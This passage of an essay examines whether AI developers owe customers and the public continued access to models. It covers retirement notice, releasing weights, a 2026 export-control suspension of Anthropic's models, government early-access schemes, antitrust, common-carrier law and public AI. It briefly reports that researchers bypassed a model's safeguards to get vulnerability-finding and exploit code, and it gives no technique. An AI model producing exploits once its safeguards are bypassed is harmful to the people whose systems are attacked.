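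Safety is a better reason for withdrawing a model quickly. A carmaker should recall a car with faulty brakes however much its owner loves it. If Terre was right about GPT-4o, it was harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it. But OpenAI did not cite safety when it announced the retirement. A sudden withdrawal may also be hard on people who depend on a model emotionally, so the danger is a reason both to remove the model and to give them more help.

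Companies can also say they warned everyone. OpenAI tells developers that their software may need occasional updates to keep working, and Anthropic tells subscribers that it does not guarantee any feature. A large company whose lawyers read the contract has accepted the risk and can plan for it. An individual is much less likely to have read the terms, and may have heard Altman's assurance instead. Even customers who know that a model will be retired some day don't know from the terms that it will be retired in two weeks. The terms are therefore a good reason to refuse customers who want a model kept forever, but not those who only want time to move.

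### Notice, help with moving, data and weights

The reliance argument best supports a notice period long enough for a careful customer to switch models. The clinic needs about 120 days to check a replacement, so the 183 days' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-5 would have been enough, but the 92 days for GPT-4o and the 60 for Claude Opus 4.5 would not. Anthropic released the replacement for Opus 4.5 about two months before giving notice, so a clinic that began testing it immediately would just have managed, but it would have had to start before it knew when the old model would be retired.

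Customers can also reasonably expect help moving to a new model. Both companies recommend replacements and publish migration guides. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large businesses and universities can turn on some older models in ChatGPT for a limited period. OpenAI could offer individuals the same access for a few months. A developer could also let customers use the replacement for free while they compare it with the old model.

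Letting customers take their data with them costs little. OpenAI normally deletes a business customer's content within 30 days of the end of the contract, so the customer needs to save it before then. Some customers have also paid to fine-tune an OpenAI model, which means training their own version of it on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down the original model, it shuts down these versions too. Customers cannot take them elsewhere, though they can reuse their examples to train another model.

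Publishing the old weights would solve that problem, because customers could then run the model on chips they pay for themselves. In September, someone on OpenAI's forum asked the company to release the weights of its video model, Sora 2, before shutting it down. Misuse is a fairly weak objection to releasing a text model from 2024, because people can already download much stronger ones. But weights may reveal trade secrets, and nobody can recall them if a model turns out to be harmful. People who think GPT-4o reinforced delusions, for example, would want fewer copies of it.

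If a company has given customers enough time to move to another model, their reliance on the old one does not oblige it to give them the weights. If it has not given them enough time and refuses to keep the model running at any price, it should at least consider licensing another firm to run it. That firm could keep the safeguards in place and withdraw the model if a serious flaw were found.

### People who never had the model

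People who never used a model have no claim based on reliance. A security firm that Anthropic denied access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 may have been treated unfairly, but Anthropic did not encourage it to depend on the model and then take it away. The firm would have to base a claim to access on something else, such as its need for the model or Anthropic's power over its market. People who use free ChatGPT can have a reliance claim even though they have paid nothing, because OpenAI invited them to use it and some have planned their work or studies around it.

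The clinic's patients have never had an account with the developer, yet they will miss appointments if the software fails. The developer cannot know who they are or what they need, so it can best protect them by giving the clinic enough time to prepare for the change.

Duties to existing customers can conflict with the interests of people waiting for access to a new model, because chips running the old model cannot run the new one at the same time. Existing customers should usually have priority during a reasonable notice period, because they need time to change their plans. After that, their preference for a familiar model is a weak reason to delay a hospital's access to a better one.

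If companies had to keep every model they release running forever, they would have a reason to release fewer, which would hurt people who don't have access to one. They might also label more models as previews to avoid the duty. Two weeks' notice is fair for a model that customers are only trying out, but not for one that the company has spent a year encouraging hospitals to use.

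## What governments and courts can compel

A government can make a developer withdraw a model immediately, even if the developer has promised its customers sixty days' notice. So far, American officials have mostly used this kind of power to delay access, narrow it or obtain it for themselves. People who think AI companies owe the public access may hope that governments will use it to widen access instead. Existing law gives courts few grounds for ordering a company to share a model that it keeps in-house.

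### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Its other models were unaffected.

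The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, at whom the order wasn't aimed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

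Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not restrict.

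Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check how serious it was. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's share sale, reports that the White House called the bypass "very serious" and kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting flaws, reviewed the public technical account and thought the model was working as intended. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. According to Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. On Sacks's account, the order was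 a harsh response to a stubborn company, but if Anthropic was right, the government could have asked for a repair and set a deadline.

The order hurt people outside the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to improve security, but it also interrupted independent security testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models.

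On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general release the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored model was slightly less useful to customers.

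Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years before. Still, the government ended up with more than it had before, while the public only regained its previous access.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

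Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the order. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China. Its letter covered every foreign national except lawful US residents and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

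The order also treated giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, even inside the United States. Under the export rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner there can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a foreign company with access could copy Fable by distillation. The essay finds that reply weak, because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, and the rules don't treat sharing the finished program as a release.

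Other lawyers are less sceptical. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky. No judge has settled the question. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A short suspension is hard to challenge because it can end before a court rules, even though nineteen days was long enough to stop a small company's work.

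Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants them to do so under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for Data Innovation also supports published rules, because a company has less reason to be open about a weakness if doing so could get its product recalled.

### Early access for the government, and GPT-5.6

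Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

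The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and gives it to the government that day. Trusted partners might get it on 31 March, and the public six weeks later, on 12 May. The government would also help choose the partners.

One provision of the order favours wider access. It directs officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure, "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Project Glasswing mostly left out such organisations at its launch. But the order does not oblige any company to supply the tools, and it expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

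The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing. That assurance soon looked weak. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release after the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

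Commentators with different politics concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary system of prior approval. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks. Trump's allies also disagreed about restricting access. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warned that limiting access to America's best models would undercut the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

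A wait of twelve days did most people little harm, and it gave government testers time with the model. The secrecy is a bigger problem than the delay. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would affect a European agency that wants to test a new model. In an American example from Conner's earlier article, officials working under secret rules could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and voters would have no way to tell. There is no evidence that officials have done this.

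### The Defense Department's demand

In early 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Talks failed in late February. In addition to Trump's order to federal agencies, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic also lost a $200 million contract.

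The company brought two cases because the department had relied on two laws. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 procurement law, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The order to agencies and one designation | A separate designation under the 2018 law |
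| First ruling | 26 March: blocked both while the case went on | 8 April: refused to pause the designation, but sped up the case |
| Latest ruling | August: largely for Anthropic | September: upheld the designation, with the judges divided |
| What comes next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The courts differed over how far judges may question a decision about national security. In March, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its views, which the First Amendment forbids. The Washington court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But at the hearing in May, two of its three judges doubted they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according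 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

After the first rulings, MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts and that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Other agencies could still use it, as could contractors in their other work. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the California case had again gone against the government, which left the Washington designation as the main restriction.

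The government punished Anthropic for refusing to supply Claude on the government's terms, but did not order it to do so. As a result of the punishment, soldiers and many civil servants had less access to Claude than before.

### Whether the government speaks for the public

If the public collectively has a claim to frontier models, an elected government is the obvious party to press it. It can act for people who will never read a company's terms of service, and it is responsible for defending them. Someone with this view may argue that Anthropic had no right to overrule the Pentagon about lawful uses, since Congress decides what is lawful and nobody elected Anthropic's founders.

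That argument has force against a company that tries to set military policy. It is weaker on the question of access, because a government is also a customer with its own purposes. The NSA kept using Mythos while the administration opposed giving it to more civilians, according to The Next Web. A department that wants to analyse intelligence reports faster may be serving the public well, but nobody outside the department gets to use the model. When the disputed use is surveillance of Americans, the government is claiming the model on behalf of people it might use the model against.

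The American government also answers only to the American public. The June order sorted people by nationality, so a nurse in Nairobi lost access to Fable 5 because officials in Washington were worried about American security. They may have been right to put Americans first, since that is their job. But Anthropic's stated purpose concerns humanity, and if the nurse has a claim, the Commerce Department cannot waive it.

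A government most plausibly acts for the public when it follows a published law, has a purpose beyond its own departments, and can be challenged by the people affected. Helping rural hospitals get security tools is clearly such a purpose. The June suspension may have had one too, but the government kept its evidence and its standard secret. Officials can reasonably refuse to publish a working jailbreak, but they could show the evidence to a judge in private and publish the standard a jailbreak must meet before they recall a model.

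### Refusing to deal with rivals and customers

Could a court order a company to release its best model? Larch 5 is the invented model that its developer used for research and never sold. Suppose the developer also sells a service that uses Larch 5 to scan software for flaws, and a competing security firm wants to buy the model itself.

American competition law generally lets a business choose its customers. The main exception concerns monopolists. The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then stopped, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. It had given up sales it used to make willingly, and had no convincing business reason except to weaken a competitor.

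The court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A federal law required the telephone company Verizon to share parts of its network with rivals, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon had done it badly. The court held that this did not violate competition law. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and noted that Verizon had never offered this kind of access voluntarily. It also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices.

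The security firm would probably lose. Larch 5's developer has no monopoly if two other companies sell comparable models. It has never sold Larch 5, so it has not broken off dealings with anyone. It can also say it needs the chips for research. The firm would have a better case if it had bought Larch 4 for two years and the developer had cut it off on the day the scanning service launched, while still selling Larch 4 to everyone else.

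Some lower courts have also recognised an "essential facilities" doctrine. In a 1983 case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, an appeals court required four things:

- A monopolist controls the facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine. A claim for access to Larch 5 would fail as long as rivals match each new model within months, because they could duplicate it. That could change if a company's internal models began to improve too fast for anyone to catch up, but a court would have to know about those models to recognize the change.

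European law applies similar tests to dominant companies. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said a refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher could use the post or newsagents, so the network was not indispensable. Larch 5 would not be indispensable either, as long as the security firm could buy a similar model elsewhere.

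In February 2025 the Court of Justice opened another route to compelling access. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that *Bronner*'s test of indispensability does not apply when a dominant company has developed a platform for other businesses to use. Refusing access to one of those businesses can then be unlawful even if that business could survive without the platform. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may charge a fair price.

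The security firm would say that the developer's programming interface is such a platform and that Larch 5 is its newest feature. The developer would answer that it built Larch 5 for itself, so *Bronner* applies. That argument is stronger for a model that has been used only for research than for one that already runs a commercial service, but no court has decided the point. If the developer is right, a company that sells its models widely takes on more duties than one that keeps them all in-house, which is a strange result for anyone who wants wider access.

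In any case, competition law would not directly help most of the public. These cases are about keeping markets competitive, and a hospital that wants Larch 5 to protect its own computers does not compete with the developer. The hospital could benefit only if a rival's lawsuit led to a better or cheaper product.

### Common carriers and utilities

The moral case for treating AI as a utility has a legal counterpart in the long-standing rules for common carriers, such as railways, ferries and telephone companies. Because these businesses offer to serve everyone, they must do so at reasonable rates and without unreasonable discrimination. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses because so much of the region's trade had to pass through them.

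Whether a business is a common carrier usually depends on whether it presents itself as serving everyone. A railway, for example, has to sell tickets for its scheduled trains but doesn't have to carry passengers on a prototype. Fable 5.2 might count as a service offered to everyone, since anyone who accepts the terms can buy it. Larch 5 would not, because it isn't on general sale.

Common-carrier rules could considerably help customers of models already on sale. American telephone companies generally need a regulator's permission before they withdraw a service from a community. A similar rule for AI would have made OpenAI justify the fifteen days' notice it gave for GPT-4o. A freelance programmer who pays list price might also be able to challenge the discounts her largest competitors get. Carriers have always been allowed to refuse dangerous cargo, so safety would be less of an obstacle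 than it may seem.

American regulators probably could not impose such duties without a new law. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that even internet providers were not common carriers under the existing communications statute. Price control would also be awkward, because if a commission took nine months to set a fair price for a model, many customers would have switched to another by then.

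### Compulsory licences

Compulsory licences work well for the lung drug discussed earlier. TRIPS, the 1994 treaty on intellectual property, lets governments grant them. Except in an emergency, a firm that wants one must usually try to agree on terms with the patent's owner first. The owner must receive adequate payment. The American government can also use any patented invention itself, and the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot stop the use.

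A patent has to explain how the invention works, so a second drug company can start production once it has permission. Nobody can rebuild Larch 5 from a patent, because the developer protects the weights by keeping them secret. Permission to use the weights would be useless without a copy, so a government would have to order the company to hand them over. In the United States it would probably have to pay for them, since the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. By the time a court had settled the price, a better model might be available to download for free.

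Ordering a company to provide a service would be simpler than taking its weights. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, American presidents have made companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. Trump used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. A president might try to use it to get a scanning service to hospitals during a wave of attacks. That would be the nearest American equivalent of compelled public access, but the president would choose who benefited and could also use the act to get services for the Pentagon.

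The clearest power to compel access in Europe is the European Commission's authority, in force since August 2026, to require the developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market to let officials evaluate the model. This helps the public only indirectly, and it may not cover a model that a company keeps entirely internal.

Legislatures could go further than any of these rules. A statute might require companies to offer each model to the public within a year of first using it internally, unless a regulator agreed that it was too dangerous. That would create a perfect duty, which courts could enforce. But a company that did not want to sell a model would then have a reason to build it in another country, or not to build it at all.

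### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The case is at an early stage.

The subscribers have to show an agreement. One company may lawfully hold back a model for a year, and its rivals may each independently do the same. If the companies agree to do it together, they may be restricting supply, like oil producers who agree to pump less. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour alone is not enough. Public statements by several chief executives that AI should slow down look more like a shared opinion than an agreement, though private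 messages could change that.

A complete victory would stop the companies from agreeing to delay models, but it would not entitle the subscribers to any particular model. Each company could still keep its best one to itself. The suit may have more effect on safety. A pause is easier for a company if its rivals pause too, and lawyers will now advise against discussing one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A pause required by law would avoid the problem because the companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement among themselves.

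### Public provision

A state that cannot easily force companies to share their models could provide models itself. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for "public AI", publicly funded infrastructure that lets everyone use and adapt competitive models. Universities, national laboratories, public utilities and nonprofits would run it and answer to the public.

Some people think that open weights alone will not be enough to give the public access to a model, because someone has to pay for the chips that run it, adapt it to local needs, and keep the service working. They compare this to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that most readers have to hire a guide, so in practice only people who can afford one get to read the books.

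Parts of such a system exist. Researchers trained BLOOM, an early open model, on a French state supercomputer with French public money. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses donated computing power from several countries to offer free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine and experiment on the inner workings of open models without owning the hardware.

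None of these gives the public a frontier model, mainly because of the cost. The largest current European project, OpenEuroLLM, includes 20 institutions and has over 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is worth about $30 million. Anthropic spent that much about every thirteen hours on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Tan and colleagues admit that the project's models are unremarkable compared with the leading open models, and that Europe has spread its resources too thinly over separate national efforts.

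Running somebody else's open model is much cheaper than training a new one. Suppose a country of ten million people gives everyone ten short exchanges a day with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each question takes 2,000 tokens and each answer 1,000, an exchange costs 1.4 cents at Moonshot's launch prices. That comes to about $51 per person a year, or $511 million for the whole country, and less if the state can run the weights for under the market price. A rich country could afford this, and its citizens would have a model about three months behind the best one on sale. Such a model is good enough for most purposes, though perhaps not for a bank defending itself against an attack.

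Such a service would depend on private companies continuing to publish weights. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Meta is moving towards closed models, and note that the Chinese company Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. A state could keep running the weights it already had, but they would soon be outdated. Its citizens would still be better protected than subscribers, who can lose access to a model overnight.

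Tan and colleagues take seriously the criticism that public technology projects are slow, wasteful and easily captured by special interests, but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and CERN, the European physics laboratory. They add that governments could pay nonprofits to do some of the work. A harder problem is that a state-run model gives the state the power to cut people off or watch what they ask. After June 2026, that is a reason to want several providers in several countries. Tan and colleagues mention proposals of this kind, including an "Airbus for AI" that national bodies would own jointly.

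Governments are also large buyers of AI, and Tan and colleagues want that spending to serve the public better. A health ministry that buys a frontier model for its own offices could seek a contract that also covers every public clinic at the same price and requires the developer to give six months' notice before retiring the model. The developer could refuse, but if it signed, the ministry could enforce those terms in an ordinary court.
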